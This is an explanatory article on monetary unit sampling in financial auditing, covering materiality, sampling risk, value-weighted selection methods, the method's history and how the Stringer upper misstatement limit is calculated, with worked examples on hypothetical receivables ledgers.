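# Monetary unit sampling in financial auditing, and what it teaches about weighting checks by consequence

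## Why auditors examine a sample, and what it has to show

Monetary unit sampling (MUS), also called dollar-unit sampling, is a method financial auditors use to choose which entries in a company's books to examine. Each dollar or euro of recorded value is one sampling unit, and the auditor examines the item that contains a selected unit, so a $50,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $5,000 one. Statisticians call the general technique probability-proportional-to-size (PPS) sampling, in which each item's chance of selection is proportional to some known size, here its recorded value. Auditors use MUS mainly to check whether a total in the accounts is too high by an amount that would matter.

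### The auditor's opinion and what counts as material

An external auditor is an accountant from outside the company who gives an opinion on whether management's financial statements follow the applicable accounting rules in all material respects. People often take this opinion to mean more than that. *Auditing Standard ASA 200 Overall Objectives of the Independent Auditor* (2025), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), makes explicit that the auditor does not vouch for the company's future or the efficiency of its managers. Nor does the auditor guarantee that the figures are right. The aim is "reasonable assurance", which is a high but not absolute level of assurance. The same phrase appears in the international standard to which ASA 200 conforms, the International Federation of Accountants' (IFAC) *International Standard on Auditing 200*.

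The AUASB considers a misstatement material if it could reasonably be expected, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, takes its test from a 1976 Supreme Court judgment on securities law. Under that test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Neither test gives a number, but an auditor needs one to plan a sample. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* therefore requires the auditor to set a specific amount for the statements as a whole, taking into account the company's earnings and other factors. That amount is a judgement about investors, and it remains one whatever the auditor later calculates from it.

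The auditor also sets a tolerable misstatement for each account tested, which is the largest total misstatement the auditor can accept in the tested population. The PCAOB wants this figure to be below the materiality level for the financial statements as a whole, because errors add up across accounts. Suppose that $200,000 would be material for a company and that the auditor allowed each of four accounts the full $200,000. Each account could be overstated by $190,000 and still pass, and the statements would be wrong by $760,000.

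### Why not examine everything

Checking one entry can take a lot of work. The auditor may write to a customer to confirm a debt, trace a sale to the shipping documents, or look for cash that arrived after the year's end. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, justifies sampling by comparing the cost and time of examining all the data with the harm that a wrong conclusion from a sample might do. If that comparison does not justify accepting some uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything, but the board thinks this is seldom the case. Time matters apart from money because information becomes less useful to readers as it ages. But the AUASB warns that difficulty, time and cost do not by themselves excuse an auditor from a procedure that has no alternative.

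Auditors do examine some items completely, usually large ones. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter in the 2017 sampling guide of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gives an example with $2 million of new fixed assets. Five additions for a factory expansion total $1.6 million, and 400 small ones make up the other $400,000. The auditor might examine all five and then decide whether to sample the 400. That decision depends on the risk of material misstatement in the $400,000, even though the auditor has already covered 80% of the money. The auditor also can't extend the results from the five to the other 400, because that would require a sample drawn to represent the population. Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, results from items that an auditor picked for a particular characteristic, such as their size, cannot be projected to the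 entire population.

Software has somewhat reduced the need to sample. In the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the PCAOB says that auditors sometimes run analysis tools over every transaction in an account, primarily to identify and assess risks, though some increasingly use the tools to test the details of every item as well. A program can compare every invoice with the company's shipping records, but it cannot so easily establish that a customer accepts the debt or that the shipping record is genuine. Auditors still have much the same reason to sample when the evidence has to come from outside the company's data or from somebody's judgement.

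### Errors in what is recorded, and things never recorded

An item's recorded amount is its value in the books. Its audited amount is what the auditor finds that value should be. If the books show $1,000 for a customer who owes $800, the item is overstated by $200. If they show $700 instead, it is understated by $100.

Auditors also distinguish between existence and completeness, which they test in opposite directions. To test existence, the auditor starts from an entry in the books, such as a $1,000 debt, and checks whether there is a customer who owes it. To test completeness, the auditor starts from other evidence, such as a shipping document showing that goods left the warehouse, and checks whether anyone recorded the sale. The PCAOB states that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The list from which an auditor draws a sample is the sampling frame, and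 an item missing from it will not turn up in a sample of any size. In MUS the frame is the ledger. MUS therefore suits testing whether recorded amounts are real and not too high, but the auditor needs some other procedure to find what the company left out.

### Two ways to go wrong

Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than they would by applying the same test to every item. Even careful auditors face this risk, which shrinks as the sample grows. In a PCAOB example, an auditor testing controls, the company's own routines for preventing errors, can tolerate a failure rate of 5%, examines 60 items and finds no failures. If 5% of a large population had in fact failed, the probability that 60 random draws would miss every failure is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the result is decent evidence that the failure rate is tolerable. With 30 draws the probability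 would be about 21%, and finding no failures would be rather weak evidence.

When an auditor tests a balance, sampling risk can lead to two kinds of mistake. Incorrect acceptance is concluding that the balance is not materially misstated when it is, and incorrect rejection is concluding that it is materially misstated when it is not. Auditors worry far more about incorrect acceptance because it is less likely to be discovered. After an incorrect rejection, the auditor gathers more evidence and management investigates. This takes time, but it ordinarily shows that the balance was sound. After an incorrect acceptance, nobody has a reason to look again, and the misstatement reaches investors with the auditor's opinion attached. The AUASB even excludes incorrect rejection from its definition of audit risk, on the ground that the risk of wrongly finding a set of accounts materially misstated is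 ordinarily insignificant.

This ranking is sensible for auditing, but it depends on a rejection leading to further work before anything worse. If a bad sample result immediately triggered a penalty, incorrect rejection would be a serious error.

Statisticians usually speak of confidence where auditing standards speak of risk, and one is the complement of the other: a 5% risk of incorrect acceptance corresponds to 95% confidence. How low the risk must be depends on what other evidence the auditor has. The PCAOB offers a rough model,

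TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP),

in which TD is the allowable risk of incorrect acceptance for the sample and AR is the overall risk that the auditor will accept for the account. IR, inherent risk, is the account's susceptibility to a material misstatement before any controls operate. CR, control risk, is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch such a misstatement, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other tests miss it too. Take AR as 5% and inherent risk as 100%. If the auditor puts no trust in the controls and runs no other tests, CR and AP are also 100%, and the sample may carry a risk of only 5%. If the auditor judges that controls would miss a material misstatement half the time and other tests 30% of the time, the allowable risk rises to 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, and a much smaller sample will do. The board does not offer this as a complete formula, and the inputs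 are subjective assessments, so the 33% is no more exact than the guesses that went into it. Still, the arithmetic shows where 95% confidence belongs: in an audit where the sample has to carry the whole burden.

The model also assumes that the auditor handles each selected item correctly. Non-sampling risk is the risk that this assumption fails. An auditor may fail to recognise a false invoice, or may choose a test that cannot reveal the error, such as confirming recorded receivables to find unrecorded ones. Fraud increases the risk because people who collude can forge the documents that the auditor inspects, and the AUASB does not expect auditors to be experts in authentication. A larger sample does not help if the auditor cannot recognise a forged invoice. The PCAOB, in wording that stays in force until an amendment takes effect on 15 December 2026, holds that adequate planning and supervision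 can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level, but it gives no measurement to support this. When an auditor reports 95% confidence, the figure accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not for mistakes in examining it.

### The share of items and the share of money

"How much of this ledger is wrong?" can mean what share of the items contain an error or what share of the money is misstated. The control test above measured the share of items, which made sense because a missed approval counts the same whatever the size of the payment. For a balance in the financial statements, the share of money is the measure relevant to materiality.

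The answers can differ widely because value in accounts is often concentrated in a few items. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021) gives the example of a population in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. Here is an invented ledger of five customer debts with those proportions, and two sets of errors it might contain.

| Customer | Recorded amount | Audited amount, many small errors | Audited amount, one large error |
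|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $90,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| B | $4,000 | $3,600 | $4,000 |
| C | $3,000 | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| D | $2,000 | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| E | $1,000 | $900 | $1,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $99,000 | $70,000 |
| Items in error | | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Money overstated | | $1,000 (1%) | $30,000 (30%) |

With many small errors, four customers in five have a wrong balance, but the total is off by only 1%. Someone should find out why the billing is so inaccurate, but an investor would hardly care. With one large error, nearly a third of the recorded money does not exist, even though four customers in five have a correct balance.

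If an auditor picks a single customer, with each equally likely to be chosen, the chance of finding an error is 80% in the ledger that is nearly right and 20% in the ledger that is badly wrong. Equal chances are appropriate for estimating the share of items in error. But when the auditor is checking the total, they direct most of the effort to debts that could not change the total much.

In the calculations, "share of money wrong" means the overstatement as a share of all recorded money, not the full value of every item that contains an error. In the ledger with one large error, customer A accounts for $90,000, or 90% of the recorded money, but only $30,000 of that is false, so the share of money wrong is 30%.

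### A receivables balance of $5,000,000

A hypothetical company's books show $5,000,000 of receivables, the amounts its customers owe it. The auditor sets tolerable misstatement at $150,000, or 3% of the recorded total, and wants 95% confidence. The auditor is concerned about overstatement, meaning debts that do not exist or are smaller than the books show. Receivables the company never recorded need a separate test.

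The misstatement projected from the sample has to be far enough below the tolerable misstatement to allow for sampling error. An auditor first projects the sample's misstatements to the population. In the simplest case, which the PCAOB illustrates, an auditor who examines every twentieth item and finds $3,000 of overstatement multiplies by 20 and projects $60,000. Another sample from the same books would have given a different figure, and the true total may well be higher than the projection. The PCAOB also gives the example of a $1 million balance with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. A projection of $10,000 may leave the auditor reasonably assured, while one close to $50,000 may leave too high a risk that the actual misstatement exceeds the limit. By the same proportion, a projection of $30,000 for the $5,000,000 of receivables would leave a comfortable margin below the tolerable misstatement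 of $150,000, but a projection of $140,000 would not.

The auditor needs an upper misstatement limit, an amount that the total misstatement does not exceed at the stated confidence, of $150,000 or less. The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many samples. If the receivables were overstated by more than $150,000, the procedure should lead the auditor to accept them in no more than 5 samples out of 100. The 95% is not the probability that a balance that passed is free of material overstatement, because that also depends on how likely such an overstatement was before sampling.

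## Selecting items in proportion to recorded value

To draw a monetary unit sample from the $5,000,000 of receivables, the auditor treats the ledger as five million individual dollars, numbered in the order the customers appear. If the auditor decides on 100 selections, the sampling interval is the total recorded value divided by the sample size, or $50,000, and each selection represents that many dollars of the ledger.

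The auditor keeps a running total of the recorded amounts, which gives every customer a range of dollar numbers. The auditor then picks a random starting number between 1 and 50,000. If it is 17,000, the auditor selects dollar 17,000 and every 50,000th dollar after it (67,000, 117,000, 167,000 and so on) to the end of the ledger. The first five customers might look like this:

| Customer | Recorded amount | Dollar numbers | Selected dollars | Chance of selection |
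|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $12,000 | 1 to 12,000 | none | 24% |
| 2 | $30,000 | 12,001 to 42,000 | 17,000 | 60% |
| 3 | $400 | 42,001 to 42,400 | none | 0.8% |
| 4 | $120,000 | 42,401 to 162,400 | 67,000 and 117,000 | certain |
| 5 | $8,600 | 162,401 to 171,000 | 167,000 | 17.2% |

When a selected dollar falls in a customer's balance, the auditor examines the whole balance. *Audits of Grant or Contribution Programs*, from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, applies the same rule to public grants, so the auditor runs the full set of tests on the entire project file.

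Each chance in the last column is the share of possible starts that select that customer. Any start from 12,001 to 42,000 selects customer 2. That is 30,000 of the 50,000 possible starts, or 60%. For any balance smaller than the interval, the chance is the recorded amount divided by the interval.

A customer who has overpaid has a negative balance, which can't be selected in proportion to its value. HighBond's audit software, according to its guide *Monetary unit sampling*, counts such a balance at its absolute value, so a large credit is as likely to be selected as an equally large debt. Other auditors remove credits and test them separately. They must also test zero balances separately, because those have no chance of selection.

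### Balances as large as the interval

Customer 4 owes more than two intervals, so every start selects it at least twice. 60% of the starts select it twice and the other 40% select it three times, but the auditor learns nothing more from the repeat selections. Auditors therefore often remove every balance at or above the interval before they draw the sample, and examine those balances in full.

These balances are then no longer part of the sampled population. *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods* (Horgan, 1998) quotes 1990 Canadian guidance that auditors should report errors in high-value items separately and add them to the projection from the sample. If customer 4 really owes $114,000, the auditor counts the overstatement as $6,000 and does not project it to other customers.

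If customer 4 were the only balance that large, removing it would leave $4,880,000. The same interval would then give 97 or 98 selections, and every other customer would keep the same chance as before. But the customers selected may change. Customer 5, for example, moves up to dollars 42,401 to 51,000, so a start of 17,000 no longer selects it. An auditor who wanted 100 selections from the remainder would have to shorten the interval to $48,800, then check again for balances that the shorter interval had made certain to be selected.

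### Estimating the total misstatement

The auditor then uses the errors in the selected balances to estimate the misstatement in the whole ledger. Suppose customer 2 owes $27,000 instead of the recorded $30,000. The taint, which is the misstatement divided by the recorded amount, is 10%. The selected dollar represents $50,000 of the ledger, so the auditor projects a misstatement of 10% of $50,000, or $5,000. If customer 5 does not exist, the taint is 100% and the projection is $50,000. This is more than the false balance of $8,600 because a balance that small usually isn't selected, so each one that is selected has to represent several that aren't.

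Statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, and *Unequal probability sampling*, a chapter in an online textbook, gives it for n independent draws. Write x for an item's recorded amount, e for its misstatement and B for the total recorded value. On each draw an item's chance is p = x/B, and the estimate is

Ê = (1/n) Σ e/p = (B/n) Σ e/x,

where the sums run over the selected items. B/n is the sampling interval and e/x is the taint, so the estimate is the interval multiplied by the sum of the taints. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. A draw produces the value e/p with probability p, so its average over the ledger is Σ p × (e/p), which is Σ e, the true total misstatement.

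How far a single estimate is likely to stray depends on the variance:

V(Ê) = (1/n) Σ p (e/p − E)² = (B²/n) Σ p (t − T)².

The sums now run over the whole ledger. E is the true total misstatement, t is an item's taint, and T is E/B, the share of all recorded money that is wrong. The variance therefore depends on how much the taints differ from one another, weighted by recorded amount. If every balance is overstated by exactly 2%, every t equals T and the variance is zero. Any sample of 100, or even a single selection, would project exactly $100,000.

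Rearranging the same formula as (1/n)(B Σ e²/x − E²) makes the effect of small items easier to see. A $500 error adds 90 times as much to the sum in a $500 balance as in a $45,000 balance. The auditor rarely selects the small balance, but projects a large amount from it when they do.

### Against equal chances and stratification

Instead of weighting by value, the auditor can give every item the same chance of selection or stratify the ledger. In stratification, which the AUASB recommends when items vary widely in size, the auditor splits the population into groups, often by monetary value, samples each group and projects each result separately. The auditor can then give large items more attention without tying each item's chance exactly to its amount.

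The table compares the three methods on another invented ledger of $5,000,000, in which 100 large customers owe $45,000 each and 1,000 small ones owe $500 each. It gives the standard deviation of the estimated total, which is the square root of the variance and roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true total. Each method uses 100 independent draws, and the stratified sample takes 50 from each group.

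| Where the overstatement is | True total | Proportional to value | Equal chances | Two strata |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every balance is 2% too high | $100,000 | $0 | $28,000 | $0 |
| 200 small customers do not exist | $100,000 | $70,000 | $21,000 | $28,000 |
| 2 large customers do not exist | $90,000 | $66,000 | $211,000 | $89,000 |

Weighting by value does badly when the false customers are small. About 90 of the 100 draws go to large customers, where nothing is wrong, and each of the few remaining draws that finds a false balance adds $50,000 to the projected error. Giving every customer an equal chance of selection works much better in that case, but it fails when two large customers are false. An equal-chance sample then misses both 83% of the time, compared with 16% for a value-weighted sample, and when it finds one, the projected error is $495,000.

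So weighting by value is not always the most accurate method, even for estimating money. Its advantage is that it limits the variance of the estimate when the errors are overstatements. An overstatement normally cannot exceed the recorded amount, so taints lie between 0 and 100%, and a single selection can add no more than one interval to the projected error. The variance therefore cannot exceed B²T(1 − T)/n, wherever in the ledger the overstatement lies. With 2% of the money wrong and 100 draws, the standard deviation is at most $70,000, which is the figure in the table's worst case. Understatements can exceed the recorded amount, so this limit does not apply to them.

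Real errors are not close to proportional either. The National Academies Press' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* summarises two studies of the question. Ramage, Krieger and Spero found in 1979 that the size of errors grew roughly in proportion to recorded amounts. In 1981, Johnson, Leitch and Neter studied 55 audits of receivables and 26 of inventory. They looked for a strong linear relation in 20 audits and found none, though errors in larger items varied more. They also found that receivables were often overstated by 100%. In the two British-currency ledgers that Horgan used, only 5.5% and 8% of the sampled accounts were wrong, but 44% and 75% of those errors were complete overstatements. Because most taints are zero and many of the rest are 100%, the variance is far from zero. I would therefore justify the method by the cap on overstatement rather than by proportional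 errors.

Survey statisticians generally prefer stratification for a different reason. A survey usually measures many things at once, and *Unequal probability sampling* calls weighting by one size measure a major problem in that case, because selection probabilities that suit one question may suit others badly. The chapter adds that stratification improves accuracy whatever the variable. That holds when draws are allocated in proportion to the number of items in each group, but on the ledger above this would send only 9 of the 100 draws to the large customers and leave the standard deviation for two false large customers at about $210,000. An auditor testing a balance has less to lose by weighting for size, because the main question is the total in money. Stratification remains useful when risk depends on something other than size. The AUASB gives the example of grouping debts by age to test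 the allowance for customers who may not pay.

### Systematic, random and cell selection

Taking every 50,000th dollar is systematic selection, in which only the starting point is random. Customers are therefore not selected independently of each other. In the first ledger, every starting point that selects customer 5 also selects customer 2, and no starting point selects both customer 1 and customer 2.

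Under random selection, the auditor instead draws 100 random numbers between 1 and 5,000,000. Several may land on the same customer, and large customers may be missed. Customer 4, which systematic selection is certain to include, has about a 9% chance of being missed. Cell selection is a compromise in which the auditor divides the line into 100 cells of $50,000 and draws one random dollar from each. A balance that straddles two cells may be selected twice or not at all, so even a $50,000 balance split evenly between two cells has a 25% chance of being missed. With either method, the auditor has to take out the large balances beforehand to be sure of examining them.

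Systematic selection can give very misleading results if the order of the file has a pattern that matches the interval, and the AUASB tells auditors to rule this out. Suppose that 1,000 customers owe $5,000 each, that the file lists the company's ten branches in rotation, and that one branch has invented all its customers, so $500,000, a tenth of the recorded money, is false. An interval of $50,000 spans exactly ten customers, so all 100 selections fall in the same branch. From nine out of ten starting points, the auditor finds no false customers. From the other, the auditor selects only false customers and projects an error of $5,000,000. The estimate is still right on average, but that doesn't help an auditor who draws one sample. With random or cell selection, the chance of finding no false customer is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

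Few ledgers are that regular, but the problem can arise without a perfect pattern. Tsay, Pierce and colleagues (2015), in *Does Systematic Selection Lead to Unreliable Risk Assessments in Monetary-Unit Sampling Applications?*, compared systematic selection with simple random sampling and found material errors in the calculated risk "at a nontrivial rate". Reliability fell as the interval became narrower and as taints grew. Although a narrower interval means a larger sample, it also means fewer possible starting points. An interval of $50,000 allows at most 50,000 different samples in whole dollars, and doubling the sample size halves that maximum.

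Horgan's simulations were more favourable to systematic selection. She drew 1,000 samples for each combination of method, sample size and error pattern, from one ledger of 3,711 mostly small accounts and another of 586 larger ones, and measured how much the upper misstatement limit varied from sample to sample. The limit usually varied least under systematic selection. In the ledger of larger accounts, with 100 selections and few errors, its variance was 26% of that under random selection. This figure rose to 78% at the highest error rate, and with only 30 selections the advantage mostly disappeared.

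Much of the gain probably comes from avoiding repeat selections of the same account. In the same ledger, 100 random draws reached 81 different accounts on average, while systematic selection always reached 100 and cell selection averaged 96. The largest account was also just below the interval for 100 selections, so systematic selection took the biggest accounts almost every time. However, Horgan generated the errors from statistical models, and such a simulation provides little evidence about a ledger whose errors follow the order of the file.

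Horgan also tested two methods that avoid the running total. In sieve sampling, the auditor draws a random number up to the interval for each item and selects the item if the number is no larger than its recorded amount. The sample size varies, and in the ledger of larger accounts a target of 100 produced samples of 78 to 129 accounts. In Lahiri sampling, the auditor picks an item at random, with every item equally likely, then draws a random number up to the largest recorded amount and keeps the item only if the number is no larger than the item's recorded amount. This suited paper records, but a computer can easily calculate the running total.

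An auditor who is unsure about the file order can use cell selection, which gave up only part of the precision in Horgan's simulations. The auditor can also shuffle the ledger and then select systematically. Hartley and Rao (1962) worked out the mathematical theory of this procedure in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*. Shuffling breaks any link between file order and errors without changing any balance's chance of selection.

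### Origins of the method

Weighting by size came from surveys of people and farms rather than auditing. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, credits Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau with the basic theory in 1943. In their design, the statistician divides the country into strata, draws one cluster from each with probability proportional to the cluster's size, and then samples within that cluster. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) calls such selection only "sometimes profitable" and gives a method for finding the probabilities that minimise variance at a fixed cost.

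Dutch auditors came to the idea while looking for ways to detect fraud. Kriens (1962), in *De methoden van De Wolff en Van Heerden*, compared two Dutch proposals using the example of an insurer's list of claims paid, in which somebody might have entered more than the documents support. P. de Wolff's method stratified the list, checking every large entry and sampling the small ones. To convert the proportion of wrong entries into an amount of money, de Wolff had to assume that every undetected false entry was as large as the cut-off between the two groups, which Kriens thought extremely cautious. A. van Heerden, in *Steekproeven als middel van accountantscontrole* (1961), avoided that assumption by treating a list totalling B guilders as a population of B numbered guilders and drawing n of them at random.

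Van Heerden's auditor accepted the list only if documents supported every selected guilder. If a fraction φ of the money is unsupported, an auditor who selects n guilders has a (1 − φ)^n chance of wrongly accepting the list. To keep that chance to 1% when 1% of the money is unsupported, the auditor must select 459 guilders, which Kriens reported as the most common sample size. Six years later, in *Het verdelen van steekproeven over subpopulaties bij accountantscontroles*, Kriens (1968) described the method as very fruitful in Dutch practice.

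At about the same time, Kenneth Stringer was developing a sampling plan at the American accounting firm Haskins & Sells, which adopted it in 1962, according to Tucker's *Initial Efforts of Kenneth W. Stringer to Develop a Statistical Sampling Plan* (1994). Stringer needed a new approach because the usual formulas, based on the normal distribution, work poorly when errors are rare. His 1963 paper described the approach in little detail. The formula for its upper limit later became known as the Stringer bound. In 1973, Rodney Anderson and Albert Teitlebaum introduced the method to more accountants in a Canadian professional magazine, calling it "dollar-unit sampling". Horgan also credits them with adapting systematic selection, which William Madow had proposed for surveys in 1949, to the dollars in a ledger.

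## Calculating the upper limit on misstatement

Suppose the auditor examines the 100 selections from the $5,000,000 of receivables and finds nothing wrong. The projected misstatement is zero, but a sample of 100 dollars out of five million can easily miss some misstated dollars. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the overstatement that would leave only a 5% chance of drawing a clean sample.

### A sample with no errors

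Take the case in which every overstated balance is entirely false. Each selection represents $50,000, so if $50,000 of the ledger is false, a sample will contain one false dollar on average, and if $100,000 is false it will contain two. Call this average λ. As long as false dollars are rare, the number in a sample closely follows the Poisson distribution, under which the probability of finding exactly k of them is

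P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

For a clean sample k is 0 and the probability is e^(−λ). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

λ = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or about 3.00.

Auditors call this number a confidence factor. An average of three false dollars per sample corresponds to three sampling intervals of misstatement, so the upper limit is 3.00 × $50,000, or $150,000. That equals the tolerable misstatement, so the auditor can accept the balance.

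The Poisson distribution is an approximation here. If a share p of the money is false, 100 independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^100, which is van Heerden's formula. Setting this probability to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%, and an exact limit of about $147,600. The Poisson limit is always slightly higher, so the approximation is conservative. Swinamer (1996), in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, explains that auditors nearly always use the Poisson factors because they are easier to tabulate. One factor works for every sample size, while the binomial limit must be recalculated for each.

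Both calculations assume that the selected dollars are drawn independently, but systematic selection does not guarantee this. In the earlier example of the branch that invented its customers, nine out of ten starting points would have led the auditor to calculate an upper limit of $150,000 when the actual overstatement was $500,000.

The limit also holds when balances are only partly false, because the same total misstatement is then spread over more of the ledger and is easier to find. If every error were a 10% overstatement, $150,000 of misstatement would have to be spread over $1,500,000 of balances. That is 30% of the ledger, so 100 random draws would almost certainly include at least one misstated balance.

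An auditor who gave every customer an equal chance of selection would get a less useful limit from the same number of clean results. In the earlier ledger of 100 customers owing $45,000 each and 1,000 owing $500 each, 100 clean draws would let the auditor say with 95% confidence that no more than 2.95% of the customers, or about 32, have a wrong balance. But all 32 might be large customers, so the limit in money would be about $1,460,000. The auditor could lower it by stratifying. Value-weighted selection gives a limit that is already in money, and the only assumption it needs about the size of undetected errors is that none exceeds the recorded amount of its balance.

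Read backwards, the formula gives the sample size. The auditor wants the factor times the interval to equal the tolerable misstatement, so the interval is $150,000 / 3.00, or $50,000, and

n = (factor × total recorded value) / tolerable misstatement = 3.00 × $5,000,000 / $150,000 = 100.

The number of customers does not appear in this formula, and the total matters only in relation to the tolerable misstatement. A $500 million ledger with a tolerable misstatement of $15 million would also need 100 selections. The same ledger would need 10,000 if the tolerable misstatement stayed at $150,000.

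The auditor can use a smaller factor when other evidence also supports the conclusion. At 90% confidence the factor is 2.303, which reduces the sample to 77. Under the PCAOB's risk model, an auditor with some trust in the controls and the other tests arrived at an allowable risk of 33%. The factor is then minus the natural logarithm of one third, or 1.10, so 37 selections with no misstatement would be enough.

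### Counting part of an error

Samples often contain balances that are only partly wrong. An auditor measures each error by its taint, which is the misstatement divided by the recorded amount. An $8,000 overstatement in a $20,000 balance has a taint of 0.4, so it counts as 0.4 of a whole error. The taint of an overstated positive balance is normally between 0 and 1, but it can be higher. If the books show that a customer owes $1,000 when the company owes the customer $200, the misstatement is $1,200 and the taint is 1.2. The formula below does not cover taints above 1 or understatements, whose taints are negative.

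The auditor also needs confidence factors for samples that contain errors. The factor for k errors is the value of λ at which a sample has a 5% chance of containing k errors or fewer. For one error, this means solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives 4.744. Swinamer lists these 95% factors:

| Errors in the sample | Confidence factor | Increase over the previous factor |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.996 | |
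| 1 | 4.744 | 1.748 |
| 2 | 6.296 | 1.552 |
| 3 | 7.754 | 1.458 |
| 4 | 9.154 | 1.400 |
| 5 | 10.513 | 1.359 |

Suppose the auditor of the $5,000,000 ledger finds two errors. One customer's balance of $20,000 should be $12,000, a taint of 0.40. Another's balance of $5,000 should be $4,500, a taint of 0.10. If the auditor treated both balances as entirely false, the limit would be 6.296 × $50,000, or $314,800. That limit is safe but higher than necessary, since neither balance is close to entirely false. If the auditor ignored both errors, the limit would stay at about $149,800, which is clearly too low. A reasonable limit lies between the two.

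The Stringer bound finds a point in between by multiplying each increase in the factor by a taint. Write J for the sampling interval, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on for the confidence factors, and m for the number of errors. The upper misstatement limit is

U = J × [F₀ + (F₁ − F₀)t₁ + (F₂ − F₁)t₂ + … + (Fₘ − Fₘ₋₁)tₘ],

with the taints ranked so that t₁ is the largest and tₘ the smallest. If every taint is 1, the intermediate factors cancel and U is simply J × Fₘ, the limit for m complete errors.

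The ranking affects the limit because the increases get smaller down the table. The limit should not depend on the order in which the auditor opened the files, so the formula needs a fixed rule. Pairing the largest taint with the largest increase gives the highest total. In this example, the opposite order would lower the limit by about $2,900.

The auditing literature was slow to explain why this formula should work. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey that covers research up to 1988, reports that not even an intuitive explanation was available. Rearranging the terms provides one. For two errors, the formula is the same as

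U = J × [F₀(1 − t₁) + F₁(t₁ − t₂) + F₂t₂].

We can picture each recorded dollar as a stack of 100 cents, with any false cents at the bottom. If the sample contains two errors, with taints of 0.40 and 0.10, the lowest 40 cents of one dollar and the lowest 10 cents of the other are false. Each of the bottom 10 layers therefore contains two errors, so its factor is F₂. Each of the next 30 contains one error, and the top 60 contain none. The Stringer bound is the average of the ordinary limits for the 100 layers. Each limit has 95% confidence by itself, but that doesn't guarantee 95% confidence for their average. However, *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) describes the bound as too conservative.

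### The limit for two errors

Auditors usually separate the limit into basic precision, projected misstatement and incremental allowance. Basic precision is F₀ × J, the limit that would apply to a clean sample. Projected misstatement is the sum of the taints times the interval. The incremental allowance is the remainder, which arises because each increase in the factor is larger than 1, so an error adds more to the limit than to the projection. Finding an error raises the best estimate of the total and also makes the auditor less sure of it.

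| | $20,000 balance | $5,000 balance | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Audited amount | $12,000 | $4,500 | |
| Misstatement found | $8,000 | $500 | $8,500 |
| Taint | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Basic precision (2.996 × $50,000) | | | $149,800 |
| Projected misstatement (taint × $50,000) | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Incremental allowance (0.748 and 0.552 × projection) | $15,000 | $2,800 | $17,700 |
| Upper misstatement limit | | | $192,500 |

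(The two projections equal the recorded amounts only by coincidence. The totals come from unrounded figures.)

Some software combines the last two parts, the projection and the allowance. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample* shows basic precision plus a single "adjusted amount" for each error that includes both. An auditor who compares output from different programs has to check whether a column contains the projection alone or the combined amount.

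An error in a balance larger than the interval, such as customer 4's $6,000, would raise the limit only by its own amount.

Basic precision makes up nearly 80% of this limit, and the errors found seem to add little. A familiar alternative, based on the normal distribution, is to add 1.645 standard errors to the projection, but this can make the limit far too low. The standard error estimated from the 100 taints is about $20,600, so the limit here would be only $59,000 and the auditor would comfortably accept the balance. But that estimate comes from two small errors and 98 zeros, and it is far too low if the ledger also contains a few wholly false balances that the sample missed. For a clean sample, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero and a limit of zero, even though a clean sample can't prove that the ledger has no misstatement.

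The survey reproduces results by Frost and Tamura (1987), who generated overstatements from a statistical model, estimated the total from samples of 100 items, and computed normal limits that the true total should have exceeded 2.5% of the time. With errors in 2% of the items, it exceeded them 33% of the time. An error rate of 2% is realistic, since the median in the 55 receivables audits that Johnson, Leitch and Neter studied was 2.4%. Frost and Tamura sampled items rather than dollars, but the limits fail for the same reason in both cases, which is that a few errors in a sample are a poor guide to the errors outside it.

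### When the limit is too high

The projected misstatement of $25,000 is only a sixth of the tolerable misstatement of $150,000, but the upper limit is $192,500, so the sample does not support accepting the balance. The sample does not show that the balance is materially misstated either, but the auditor has too little evidence to rule that out at 95% confidence.

The company will presumably correct the two balances. This removes $8,500 of overstatement and leaves a limit of $184,000 on the rest, which is still too high. Finding the cause of the errors would help much more. If both customers were billed at an old price, for example, management can look for every other invoice at that price and correct those too. The auditor can then test the corrected ledger.

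Alternatively, the auditor can examine more items. Suppose the auditor halves the interval to $25,000 by adding 100 selections midway between the existing ones, and the new selections contain the same two taints, 0.40 and 0.10. The projection stays at $25,000, but the limit falls to about $115,000, so the auditor can accept. If the additional selections were all clean, 29 would be enough. A failure like this one therefore often reflects the size of the sample more than the quality of the ledger.

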